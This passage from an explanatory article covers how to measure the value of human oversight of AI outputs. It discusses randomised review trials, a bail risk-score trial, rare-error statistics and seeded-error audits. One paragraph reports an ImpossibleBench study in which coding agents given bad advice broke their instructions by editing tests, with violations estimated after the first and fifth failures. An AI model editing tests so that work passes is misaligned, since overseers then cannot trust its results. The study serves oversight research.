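For example, suppose the model predicts success in 70% of tasks with review and 60% without, when the true rates are 80% and 60%. The predicted effect is 0.10, half the true effect. The correction for a reviewed call is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6 if the task succeeds and 2 × (0 − 0.7) = −1.4 if it fails. At the true success rate of 80%, these corrections average 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.20 among reviewed calls, or 0.10 over all calls. The corrections for unreviewed calls average zero because the prediction without review was right. Adding the average correction of 0.10 to the predicted effect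 gives an estimate of 0.20, the true effect.

A wrong prediction model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the assignment probabilities are known. Sawarni and colleagues predict the outcome of each run of a task with a model fitted only to other runs. To calculate confidence intervals, they sum the scores within each run, because all the calls in a run share one outcome.

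The blip with no-treatment continuation and the policy gain are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the relevant rule throughout. Sawarni and colleagues estimate them with *structural nested mean models*, which assume that the effect of a review is a simple function of recorded features, such as the tool proposed and whether an earlier call failed. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence intervals can be wrong too.

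A test of the assumption on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated shop customers, covered nine rules about which calls to review. It compared the model's estimates, based on 2,280 randomised runs, with results from 456 new runs that followed each rule directly. Both methods gave a positive gain for all nine rules, and their intervals overlapped for each one. This is reassuring for similar tasks, but the model's estimates may be wrong in settings where effects depend on something nobody recorded.

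On the same benchmark, reviewing calls by an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small model, raised task success for both "read" calls, which look something up, and "write" calls, which change a record. Among individual tools, the intervals for the effect of review were above zero for cancelling an order and changing its items, but the interval for changing the payment included zero. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect of reviewing read calls was close to zero, although reviewing one type of read call, for account details, had a positive effect. An operator who looked only at the average would have dropped review for all read calls, including those for account details.

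The pattern was similar in ToolSandbox, a simulated phone on which an agent manages contacts, messages and reminders. ToolSandbox gives partial credit for partly completed tasks. With the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls for time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to one tool, which builds a timestamp from a date and a time, raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

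The timestamp result is worth testing in a second experiment, but it is not yet reliable. Sawarni and colleagues report *pointwise* intervals, each with a 5% chance of missing the true value, for 49 overlapping groups in ToolSandbox. If review had no effect anywhere, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero by chance. The timestamp estimate is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, while a standard Bonferroni correction for 49 comparisons would require about 3.3. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such results in independent trials that specify the comparisons in advance.

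The estimates for rarely used tools had wide intervals. For a tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, the data were compatible with either substantial harm or substantial benefit. The method is therefore much better at detecting differences between common kinds of call than at detecting the value of reviewing a rare one. The outcome also doesn't measure severity, since a failed task in τ-bench Retail counts the same whether the agent cancelled the wrong order or left a question unanswered.

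Sawarni and colleagues also used the design to look for the points in a task when an agent is most likely to be led into breaking its instructions. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks, some with contradictory tests, they randomly gave an agent either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. The bad advice raised the rate of violations by an estimated 3.3 percentage points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first failed attempt, and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) after the fifth, when one attempt was left. The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the effect grew, but the same method could help an operator decide when an agent most needs watching.

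### Outcomes that nobody observes

Outside a simulator, the outcome is often visible only for the action that somebody took, as with the blocked payments and refused loans above. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which cases receive a label such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Comparing decision-makers by their known outcomes can therefore mislead. For example, a reviewer who blocks every doubtful payment will have an excellent record on the payments they release, even if many of the blocked payments were legitimate.

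Letting some randomly chosen blocked cases go ahead solves the problem directly. When that isn't acceptable, the way cases are already assigned may help. Many courts, for instance, assign cases to judges by rota, regardless of the facts, so strict and lenient judges receive similar cases. Researchers call this *quasi-random* assignment and use the difference in strictness as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the decision.

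Suppose the strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, 9 of whom commit a new offence, and the lenient judge releases 80, 17 of whom do. The lenient judge releases 20 more defendants and 8 more offend, so 40% of this marginal group offend. The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, and that the judges affect offending only through the decision to release.

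A company that assigns outputs to reviewers by rota could use the same method to estimate the value of overrides that strict reviewers make and lenient ones don't. The estimate would not cover outputs that every reviewer blocks, which probably include the most dangerous ones, or errors that every reviewer lets through.

### A trial of risk scores in court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that uses age and criminal history to score an arrested person's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The judge made every decision but saw the PSA's advice only in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*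 (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses interim data from this trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the advice and the PSA alone.

They count two kinds of error. A false negative is a release followed by the misconduct in question, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The loss is

R = share of false negatives + ℓ × share of false positives

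where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary bail decision relative to that of a wrong release. Selective labels hide the false positives, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Because the advice was randomised, the researchers can still tell whether it changed the number of false positives. A defendant who would stay out of trouble if released counts as a visible success if given a signature bond and a hidden false positive if given cash bail. Random assignment ensures that, apart from chance, such defendants make up the same share of cases with and without the advice. If the advice raises the share of visible successes by two percentage points, it must therefore lower the share of false positives by two points, even though the share of false positives is unknown both with and without the advice. This inference requires that defendants do not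 know whether the judge saw the advice, because knowing could change their behaviour directly. It also requires that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others, which the researchers made more plausible by using only first arrests.

The data cover 1,891 cases, according to a preprint of the study by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024). The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the PSA's recommendation and departed from it in 284 of them (30.1%). The judge saw the recommendation in the other 948 cases and departed from it in 232 (24.5%). The advice therefore changed some decisions, but it produced no statistically significant change in the share of wrong ones.

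That comparison measures what the advice adds to the judge's decisions. The judge's contribution beyond the PSA is harder to measure because no defendants were assigned to the PSA alone. After seeing the advice, the judge departed from it in 232 cases. In 162 of them, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome on a signature bond is known. In the other 70, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash bail, so that outcome is unknown. These 70 overrides raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points if all 70 people would have offended on a signature bond, and lowered it by 7.4 points if none would have.

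Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by combining both groups and using the recorded characteristics of each case to calculate the smallest and largest differences that the data allow. Although this gives only a range, they could conclude that relying on the PSA alone would lead to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions. They also gave the same information to Meta's language model Llama 3 and found that its recommendations, too, were harsher and less accurate than the judge's decisions. Llama 3 is now old, but the method can test newer models on the same cases because it needs only a model's recommendation for each.

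How strongly this favours the judge depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. With new violent crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge without the advice does better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. The result is therefore inconclusive for anyone who considers a violent crime more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary bail decision. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Only 5% of the cases involved a new violent crime, so a lenient decision-maker will usually look accurate when both errors count equally.

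The framework also counts bail as correct whenever the person would have offended on release, even if bail would not have prevented the offence. Many people pay the bail and go free, and if someone would offend either way, the judge's decision avoided no loss and was not a catch. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes scores that account for what would happen under each possible decision, and reports that they lead to substantively different conclusions from the same trial data. Estimating both outcomes generally requires stronger assumptions than the original comparison, because nobody observes both for the same person.

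### Withholding review from dangerous cases

In the Wisconsin trial, a judge decided every case, and only the score was withheld. An experiment that measures human oversight directly has to let some AI outputs take effect unchecked, and the cases that matter most for the estimate are the ones where this could do the most harm. Doctors who run clinical trials usually justify random assignment by uncertainty about which treatment is better. That justification can apply to review when nobody knows whether the benefit of catching errors outweighs the harm from bad overrides. It is much weaker when a reviewer has already identified a tenfold overdose and the random assignment requires dispensing it anyway.

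A partial remedy is to give dangerous cases a higher probability of review. A hospital might send 95% of high-risk prescriptions to a pharmacist and only half of the routine ones. The AIPW estimator and the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues use both account for this by weighting each case according to its probability of review. That probability must depend only on information recorded before cases are randomly assigned. If staff move worrying cases into the reviewed group without recording it, the recorded probabilities will be wrong, and so will the estimate. The probability must also stay below 100%, because if every high-risk prescription is reviewed, the experiment provides no evidence of what happens to such prescriptions without review.

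If each of 1,000 high-risk prescriptions has a 95% chance of review, about 50 go unreviewed, compared with about 500 at a 50% chance. This exposes far fewer patients to unchecked errors, but the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.3 times as large if outcomes vary equally among reviewed and unreviewed prescriptions.

The loss of information is worse when the value lies in rare cases. Suppose that one of the 1,000 prescriptions contains an error that would cost $250,000 and that review would certainly prevent. The true value of review is then $250 per prescription. There is a 95% chance that the prescription with the error is reviewed, in which case the simplest weighted estimate, which uses no prediction model, is zero. If it is not reviewed, it has a weight of 20 and the estimate is $5,000. The estimate is correct on average, but in any single experiment it will be far too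 low or far too high. If each prescription had an even chance of review, the estimate would be either zero or $500, but there would be a one-in-two chance that the harm occurs.

To reduce the danger, experimenters can sometimes withhold review only where someone can still reverse the output before it does harm, or compare ordinary review with more thorough review instead of no review. Comparing two kinds of review measures only the difference between them, not what either adds to the AI system alone. Reviewing every case also carries a risk. If reviewers' rare harmful overrides do more harm than their corrections prevent, universal review exposes everyone to that harm and leaves no unreviewed cases that could reveal it.

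## How many cases does an estimate need when a few of them carry the value?

A standard error indicates how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. For an average, it is the standard deviation of the cases divided by the square root of their number. In the worked example, the per-case differences have a standard deviation of about $3,540, nearly all from the two large catches. If the 10,000 outputs are a sample from a continuing stream, the standard error of the average is about $35. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gross value of $51, from −$18 to $120 per output, which is consistent with the weak z of 1.4 found earlier.

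To plan a study, statisticians turn the calculation round and ask how many cases would be enough:

n = (2.8 × standard deviation / effect)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The net gain in the example is $46 per output, so n is (2.8 × 3,540 / 46)², or about 46,000 outputs. This sample size applies to a record in which both versions of every output are scored. An experiment that randomly assigns outputs to review or no review would need about 46,000 in each group.

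A sample of 46,000 outputs contains about nine large catches on average, but it could easily contain five or fourteen. The formula assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which isn't true with so few large catches. A sample with too few of them has an average that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so its interval may not reach the true value. The 95% interval lies entirely below the true value in about 4.7% of samples of this size and entirely above it in 0.7%, when each figure should be 2.5%.

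The approximation does much worse when large catches are rarer. Suppose they occur once in 62,000 outputs, the rate at which review just pays for itself. Nearly half of all samples of 46,000 outputs would then contain none. In those samples, review appears to lose $4 per output with a standard error of about five cents. Anyone using a standard test would conclude with near certainty that review wastes money, an error the test is designed to produce in only 2.5% of samples.

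*Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) suggests a minimum sample size of 355 × s² for lopsided data, where s is the *skewness*, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For revenue per user on the search engine Bing, the skewness was about 18, so the minimum was about 114,000 users. In the worked example, the skewness is about 71, so the minimum is 1.8 million outputs, which would contain about 355 large catches.

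The estimate's precision therefore depends mainly on the number of large cases. If K equally severe cases account for nearly all the value, the standard error is about 1/√K of the estimate. That is 71% for two large cases, 33% for nine, 20% for 25 and 10% for 100. If two in every 10,000 outputs are large cases, getting 100 of them would take half a million outputs. If severity varies so much that its standard deviation equals its mean, the same precision requires twice as many outputs.

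### What an empty audit leaves open

Many audits find no large errors. If large errors occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so an audit that finds no large errors in n outputs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on their rate, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

An audit of 1,000 outputs that finds no large catch is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%. At $250,000 each, large catches could be worth up to $750 per output, 150 times the cost of review. To rule out the break-even rate of one in 62,000, an auditor would need to review about 187,000 outputs without finding a large catch. The same rule applies to harmful overrides, so if the audit of 1,000 outputs finds none of those either, they could still cost up to $750 per output.

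If a sample contains none of the rare cases that carry the value, no statistical method can recover the missing information. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) presents a proof that compares two situations. In the first, a case occasionally brings a gain of a fixed size, and all other cases are zero. In the second, a loss of the same size occurs equally rarely, and all other cases are again zero. A sample that misses the rare cases contains only zeros in both situations, so any estimator must give the same answer for both. If 2 of every 10,000 outputs bring a gain or loss of $250,000, the true average is +$50 per output in the first situation and −$50 in the second. A sample of 1,000 outputs has an 82% chance of containing no gain or loss, and the estimate is then wrong by at least $50 in one of the two situations.

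The $750 bound also depends on knowing that no error costs more than $250,000. If an error could cost $25 million, the bound from the same audit would be $75,000 per output. More generally, Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, cites a classic result of Bahadur and Savage that we can't conclude anything definite about a mean from a sample of any size without some assumption about the tail of the distribution or known limits on its values. An organisation can sometimes set such a limit. If its software cannot approve a payment above $250,000, it cannot lose more than that on one payment, although a fine or a lawsuit could still cost more.

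### Averages that resist extreme values

Statisticians have developed several alternatives to the plain average for data with extreme values. The table applies them to the worked example, where review costs $5 per output.

| Estimator | Gross value per output |
|---|---:|
| Plain mean | $50.98 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two cases at each end | $1.00 |
| Mean with differences capped at $1,000 | $1.18 |
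| Mean with differences capped at $100,000 | $20.98 |
| Median-of-means with 24 blocks | about $1 |
| Two-part model, severity fixed at $250,000 | $50.98 |
| Extreme-value model fitted to the large catches | too few cases |
| Bayesian, expecting 1 large catch in 10,000 | $38.48 |
| Bayesian, expecting 1 large catch in 1,000,000 | $1.72 |

The *plain mean* requires no choices from the analyst and is right on average, but the estimate from any one sample may be far off, as the auditor's earlier estimates of $1 and $251 were.

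A *trimmed mean* drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. It suits data whose extreme values are likely to be mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. *Capping*, or winsorising, keeps every case but replaces values above a threshold with the threshold. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) reports that eBay first chose capping for its experiments because it is simple. Kohavi and colleagues found that capping Bing's revenue per user let them detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users.

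For human oversight, both methods discard most of the value the study is meant to measure. The capped estimate depends mostly on the analyst's choice of cap and looks far more precise than it is. With a cap of $1,000, the 95% interval runs from about $0.82 to $1.54. An analyst can reasonably report this as an estimate of what the reviewer adds in ordinary cases, but it is useless as an estimate of the total.

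*Median-of-means* splits the sample at random into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. A single extreme case can distort only one block, so it hardly moves the median. Lugosi and Mendelson give the following guarantee for data with a finite variance: with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

standard deviation × √(32 × ln(1/δ) / n)

if the number of blocks is 8 × ln(1/δ), rounded up. The best general guarantee for the plain mean is the standard deviation divided by √(nδ).

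Median-of-means has an advantage over the plain mean when the analyst wants to be almost certain of avoiding a very large error. For the 10,000 outputs, with a one-in-10,000 chance of a larger error, its guaranteed error bound is about $610, compared with $3,540 for the plain mean. At the usual 5% chance, its bound is worse, at $346 compared with $158. At 5%, the method uses 24 blocks of about 417 outputs. The two large catches can affect at most two blocks, so the median of the block means is about $1. This estimate is $50 too low but well within the $346 bound. For about half the blocks to contain a large catch, each block would need about 3,500 outputs, or 83,000 in all.

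*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) proves the same type of guarantee for trimming. Both guarantees limit the error to a multiple of the standard deviation, so when two cases produce nearly all of that deviation, an estimator can leave them out and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Models of frequency and severity

A *two-part model* estimates how often large cases occur and how much each is worth, then multiplies the two. The analyst can use different data for each part, and might estimate frequency from the reviewer's record and value from insurance claims or past incidents.

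If the severity is known to be $250,000, only the frequency is uncertain. Two cases in 10,000 outputs give an exact 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 cases, which puts the net value between about $2 and $177 per output. Unlike the earlier interval, this one lies entirely above zero. But it assumes that the reviewer never makes a $250,000 mistake, which cannot be established from the record. Even if the reviewer made no such mistakes in 10,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000 by the rule of three, which would cost $75 per output.

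The model therefore needs a second frequency and severity, for large harmful overrides. A few large cases are weak evidence of whether catches or harmful overrides are more common. If the two were equally common among large cases, two large cases would both be catches a quarter of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level would need six large cases, all catches, to reject equal frequency.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, fit a model of this shape to small-business profits in seven randomised trials of microcredit, small loans to poor households. The model has a spike at zero for households with no profit or loss, one curve for profits and another for losses. For oversight, the spike would be the unchanged outputs and the curves would be catches and harmful overrides. Even with this model, the results were not robust. The estimated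 effect on the size of profits was statistically significant, but removing nine observations, 0.03% of the data, made it insignificant.

*Extreme-value models* address the severity of cases larger than any in the sample. They rely on a mathematical result that, for many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*. Under this distribution, the chance that a value exceeds the threshold by more than v is

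(1 + ξv/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets how slowly the chance falls as v grows. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ). The variance is infinite when ξ is one half or more, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

Taddy, Lopes and Gardner (2016), in *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions*, use this model for customer spending at eBay. Fewer than 0.05% of users in a typical group spent more than $2,000 in a week, but they accounted for 20% of all spending. The method averages the ordinary values directly and fits the Pareto model only above the threshold. To test it, they drew samples of 50,000 users from groups of more than ten million and compared each estimate with the whole group's average. With good prior information about the tail index, the method's typical error was 20–40% of the plain mean's. The usual standard error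 of the plain mean was only about a third of its actual error. Capping did worse than the plain mean at thresholds below $2,000, and its standard errors were always too small.

The prior information came from 100,000 other users who had spent more than $2,000. Few organisations have comparable data on severe AI errors, and the result depends heavily on the tail index, ξ. With a scale of $100,000, the average excess is $200,000 if ξ is 0.5 and $500,000 if ξ is 0.8. A handful of cases is too few to tell those values apart. Without prior information on the scale, the method of Taddy and colleagues needs at least three cases above the threshold to work, and the worked example has two.

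Müller uses extreme-value theory more cautiously, to test an average rather than estimate it. He models the eight largest and eight smallest values separately and treats the average of the rest as normally distributed. One of his simulations resembles oversight data, with 95% of values drawn from a narrow normal distribution and 5% from a very lopsided one. With 50 cases, a standard test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true mean 18.8% of the time, and Müller's test did so 12.2% of the time. With 500 cases, the rates were 9.6% and 3.2%. The drawback is a wider interval. In the larger sample, it was about 21% wider than a standard interval corrected to have the right error rate.

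*Bayesian estimates* combine the data with a prior, which is a belief about the rate and severity stated before seeing the data. Suppose an analyst expects one large catch in 10,000 outputs and gives that belief the weight of 10,000 observed outputs. After two large catches in 10,000 more, the estimated rate is 3 in 20,000, worth $37.50 per output at $250,000 per catch. A sceptic who expects one in a million, and gives that belief the weight of a million outputs, gets 3 in 1,010,000 from the same data, worth $0.74 per output. After adding about $1 per output for the ordinary cases, the analyst concludes that review easily pays for itself, and the sceptic concludes that it doesn't.

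An analyst can also put a prior on severity. If the first analyst expected large errors to cost $100,000 on average and gave that belief the weight of two cases, the two observed errors would raise the estimate to $175,000. The value of the large catches would then fall from $37.50 to about $26 per output.

A supposedly neutral prior can also give strange results. Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible rate as equally likely, estimates a rate of 1 in 1,002 after no events in 1,000 cases. If each large catch is worth $250,000, the rule would credit a reviewer who has never made one with almost $250 per output. It would subtract the same amount if it were also applied to harmful overrides. Analysts should therefore state the priors for large catches and harmful overrides, and report the estimate under at least one sceptical and one favourable alternative.

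### Why the bootstrap misleads

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the observed cases, with replacement, calculates its average, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of those averages gives the interval.

A bootstrap resample can't contain a large case if the observed sample has none. In the worked example's stream, 82% of samples of 1,000 outputs have no large case, and the bootstrap interval for those samples is roughly $0.25 to $1.70. These intervals miss the true value of $51, so a nominal 95% interval contains it at most 18% of the time.

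If the sample has exactly one large catch, a resample omits it about 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, and otherwise includes it two or more times. The resampled averages therefore cluster near $1, $251, $501 and $751, depending on how many times the catch appears. The interval is wide, as it should be, but its width comes from repeating one observed loss, so it contains no information about larger ones. Taddy and colleagues explain that when the variance is infinite, repeating the largest value in this way makes the bootstrap wrong even in very large samples. Their alternative resamples the ordinary cases and draws the large ones from the fitted Pareto model.

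When severity is limited, as in the worked example, the ordinary bootstrap becomes accurate only once the sample contains many large cases. In Müller's simulation, two versions of the bootstrap wrongly rejected the true mean about 18% of the time with 50 cases, hardly better than the standard test, and about 8% of the time with 500.

### Reporting how concentrated the value is

Readers of a study need to know how few cases its estimate depends on, and a *concentration curve* shows this. The analyst ranks the per-case differences by size and plots the running total as a share of the final total. In the worked example, the curve reaches 49% after one case and 98% after two.

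Catches and harmful overrides should have separate curves, because gains and losses can cancel. If one of the two large cases had been a harmful override, the total would be $10,000, and the remaining large catch would be 25 times that.

It also helps to recalculate the estimate after removing the one, two or five cases that contribute most to it. The next table does this separately for the worked example and for the version in which two harmful overrides cost $250,000 each.

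| Cases removed | Net value, two large catches | Net value, two large harmful overrides |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | +$45.98 | −$53.98 |
| Largest one | +$20.98 | −$28.98 |
| Largest two | −$4.02 | −$3.98 |
| Largest five | −$4.05 | −$3.95 |

Two reviewers whose records differ by $100 per output are almost indistinguishable once two cases are removed from each.

Broderick and colleagues extend this check to more complicated analyses. Their software approximates how much each observation influences the result, finds the smallest set whose removal would reverse it, and repeats the analysis without that set. In a Mexican microcredit trial with 16,561 households, the estimated effect on profit was negative. Removing one household made it positive, and removing 15 made it positive and statistically significant. Results from large samples with small standard errors could also be reversed. In a study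 of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, removing about 0.5% of the roughly 22,000 participants reversed the sign of most estimated effects on health.

This procedure differs from deleting outliers because the main estimate still includes every case. Removing the two large catches from that estimate would amount to claiming that the reviewer never made them. Deleting a case is justified if its data are wrong, for instance because someone recorded $2,500 as $250,000. An estimate can still depend on a few cases after researchers delete outliers. In a Mexican study of cash payments to poor families, the original researchers had already excluded households with very high consumption. Broderick and colleagues found that removing three more households made the effect on families who received no payment lose statistical significance.

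They don't recommend discarding results that fail the check, but they advise more caution in applying them to other populations. We should expect estimates of oversight's value to fail it, because if a reviewer's value really lies in rare catches, removing those catches will always remove the value. The check identifies the few cases where the assumed severity and counterfactual matter most, and investigators should spend their time on those.

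### Fixing the rare category in advance

An analyst who sees the results before defining the "critical" cases can choose a definition that makes the reviewer look good. If the two large catches were both transfers to new suppliers, for example, the analyst might report that review of such transfers is extremely valuable. With enough ways of dividing the data, some category will contain the successes and exclude the failures.

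Suppose an analyst tests 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level and review has no effect in any of them. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduces that chance to 5% or less. With 20 tests, it also raises the required sample from 46,000 outputs to about 88,000 for an effect of the same size and variability.

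Those calculations assume that each test has the right error rate, but that assumption fails when large cases are rare. For example, suppose 10,000 outputs include one catch that saves $250,000 and one harmful override that loses $250,000, and the analyst splits the outputs at random into 20 groups of 500. The two large cases fall into different groups 95% of the time. Review then appears to gain about $500 per output in one group and lose about $500 per output in another. These results would seem to justify keeping review in the first group and ending it in the second, even though the groups differ only by chance.

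To prevent this, the analyst should write down, before seeing any outcomes, what counts as a large case, how to estimate the harm involved and which subgroups to compare. The same threshold should apply to catches and harmful overrides. Subgroups should depend only on what is known before review, such as the size of a payment or the type of drug. "Cases where the reviewer spotted something serious" is not a valid subgroup, because by definition it includes the successes and leaves out the serious errors the reviewer missed.

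A team also needs to decide in advance when the study will end. If it collects data until the first large catch and then reports the rate, it will overstate the rate on average. For a true rate of 2 in 10,000, the average reported rate is about 8.5 times too high, because some teams will see a large catch very early.

When an important category becomes obvious only from the results, the analyst can still report it as a hypothesis and test it on new cases. Using half of the existing record to find categories and the other half to test them rarely helps here, because a record with two large catches would have about one in each half.

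## How can rare errors be studied without waiting for them?

An organisation that waits for large errors to occur may need hundreds of thousands of outputs to see enough of them. It can learn faster by planting known errors in the reviewer's work, auditing risky outputs more heavily, comparing what two reviewers find in the same outputs, or stress-testing reviewers on cases where the AI system fails badly. Planted errors and stress tests measure how often a reviewer notices an error. Audits and second reviewers help estimate how many errors there are and how many got through. Estimating the reviewer's value requires both kinds of measurement, and most of the biases in these methods make review look better than it is.

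### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known error that an evaluator places among real cases to see whether the reviewer finds it. The evaluator collects or writes errors of the kind that matter, inserts them at random and records what the reviewer does. The share found is the *detection rate*. The evaluator has to remove each seeded error before it takes effect, or the test will cause the harm it is supposed to study. The evaluator should also insert some correct outputs, because a reviewer who objects to everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

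Airports have the most developed version of this kind of planted test, called *threat image projection*. Software superimposes a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb on the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software displays a message that it was a test. Many countries require the system. At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

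Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the projected images were, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag (8%).

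Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would find real threats, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. This part of the bias is limited. Even if screeners found every unrealistic image (34% of the total), an overall hit rate of 88% means they found about 82% of the others, since (88 − 34) / 66 = 0.82. But screeners rarely see a real bomb, so they may not know how the realistic-looking images differ from one.

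The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners. Those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test. An employer could therefore use seeded errors to decide which reviewers need training, even if the detection rate is too high to use for estimating the value of review.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

Besides unrealistic seeds, another problem is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first experiment on it, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30% of targets that appeared in 1%. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes a later experiment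 with X-ray images of luggage. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% of the same weapons when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a research session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed a smaller share of the cancers. Part of the difference may be that people concentrate harder in a research session than in a normal working day. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same effect in new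 airport screeners.

Most of these experiments stop at a prevalence of 1% or 2%, but the large errors in the worked example occur in only 0.02% of outputs. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer items using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Game players aren't professional reviewers, and some rare items may be harder to recognise. Still, a reviewer with an excellent record on common errors could be poor at finding rare ones.

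Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner, or they may need more evidence before they report a target, which would also reduce false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

Adding errors to a seeded test changes the detection rate the test is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another block, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%, and the students found more of the Ts in the original 250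 displays. In a later experiment with two different targets, the hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The gain depended on which target the researchers seeded. When the students were looking for both a T and an O, but the extra displays contained only one of them, they did not get better at detecting the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the extra displays drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the frequently seeded target, without making them inspect more items overall.

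A hospital that plants tenfold overdoses in prescriptions indefinitely may get a fair estimate of how often its pharmacists catch real ones. The estimate will probably be too high if the hospital stops after a month. It is also of little use for judging how often pharmacists catch dangerous drug combinations if the hospital never planted any.

False alarms can change as well. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work by Wolfe's group in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. If the reviewer can change the output, a false alarm can lead to a harmful override.

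Seeding errors at a low rate reduces these distortions but takes longer. If a reviewer finds 90 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 82% to 95%. Including 100 seeded errors takes 100,000 outputs at a rate of one per 1,000. It takes only 2,000 outputs at one per 20, but the reviewer then encounters errors often.

### Auditing risky outputs more often

Seeded errors cannot show how many real errors the reviewer missed. To find that out, an auditor has to re-examine outputs the reviewer approved, and a random sample of them will contain very few errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues faced a similar shortage, because only about a tenth of the airport's projected threats were misses. They made misses a quarter of the images in their study and corrected the results afterwards.

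An auditor can group outputs by risk, using only information from before the review, and give riskier groups a higher chance of audit. The auditor then counts each error found as one divided by its chance of selection. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, the same correction used for unequal chances of review in the randomised experiments above.

Suppose a reviewer has approved 10,000 outputs, and an automatic check flags 500 of them as risky. An auditor examines all 500 and finds 20 errors. Because every flagged output was examined, each of these errors counts once. The auditor also examines 500 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and finds one error. That output had a one-in-19 chance of selection, so it counts as 19 errors. The estimated total is 20 + 19 = 39 missed errors.

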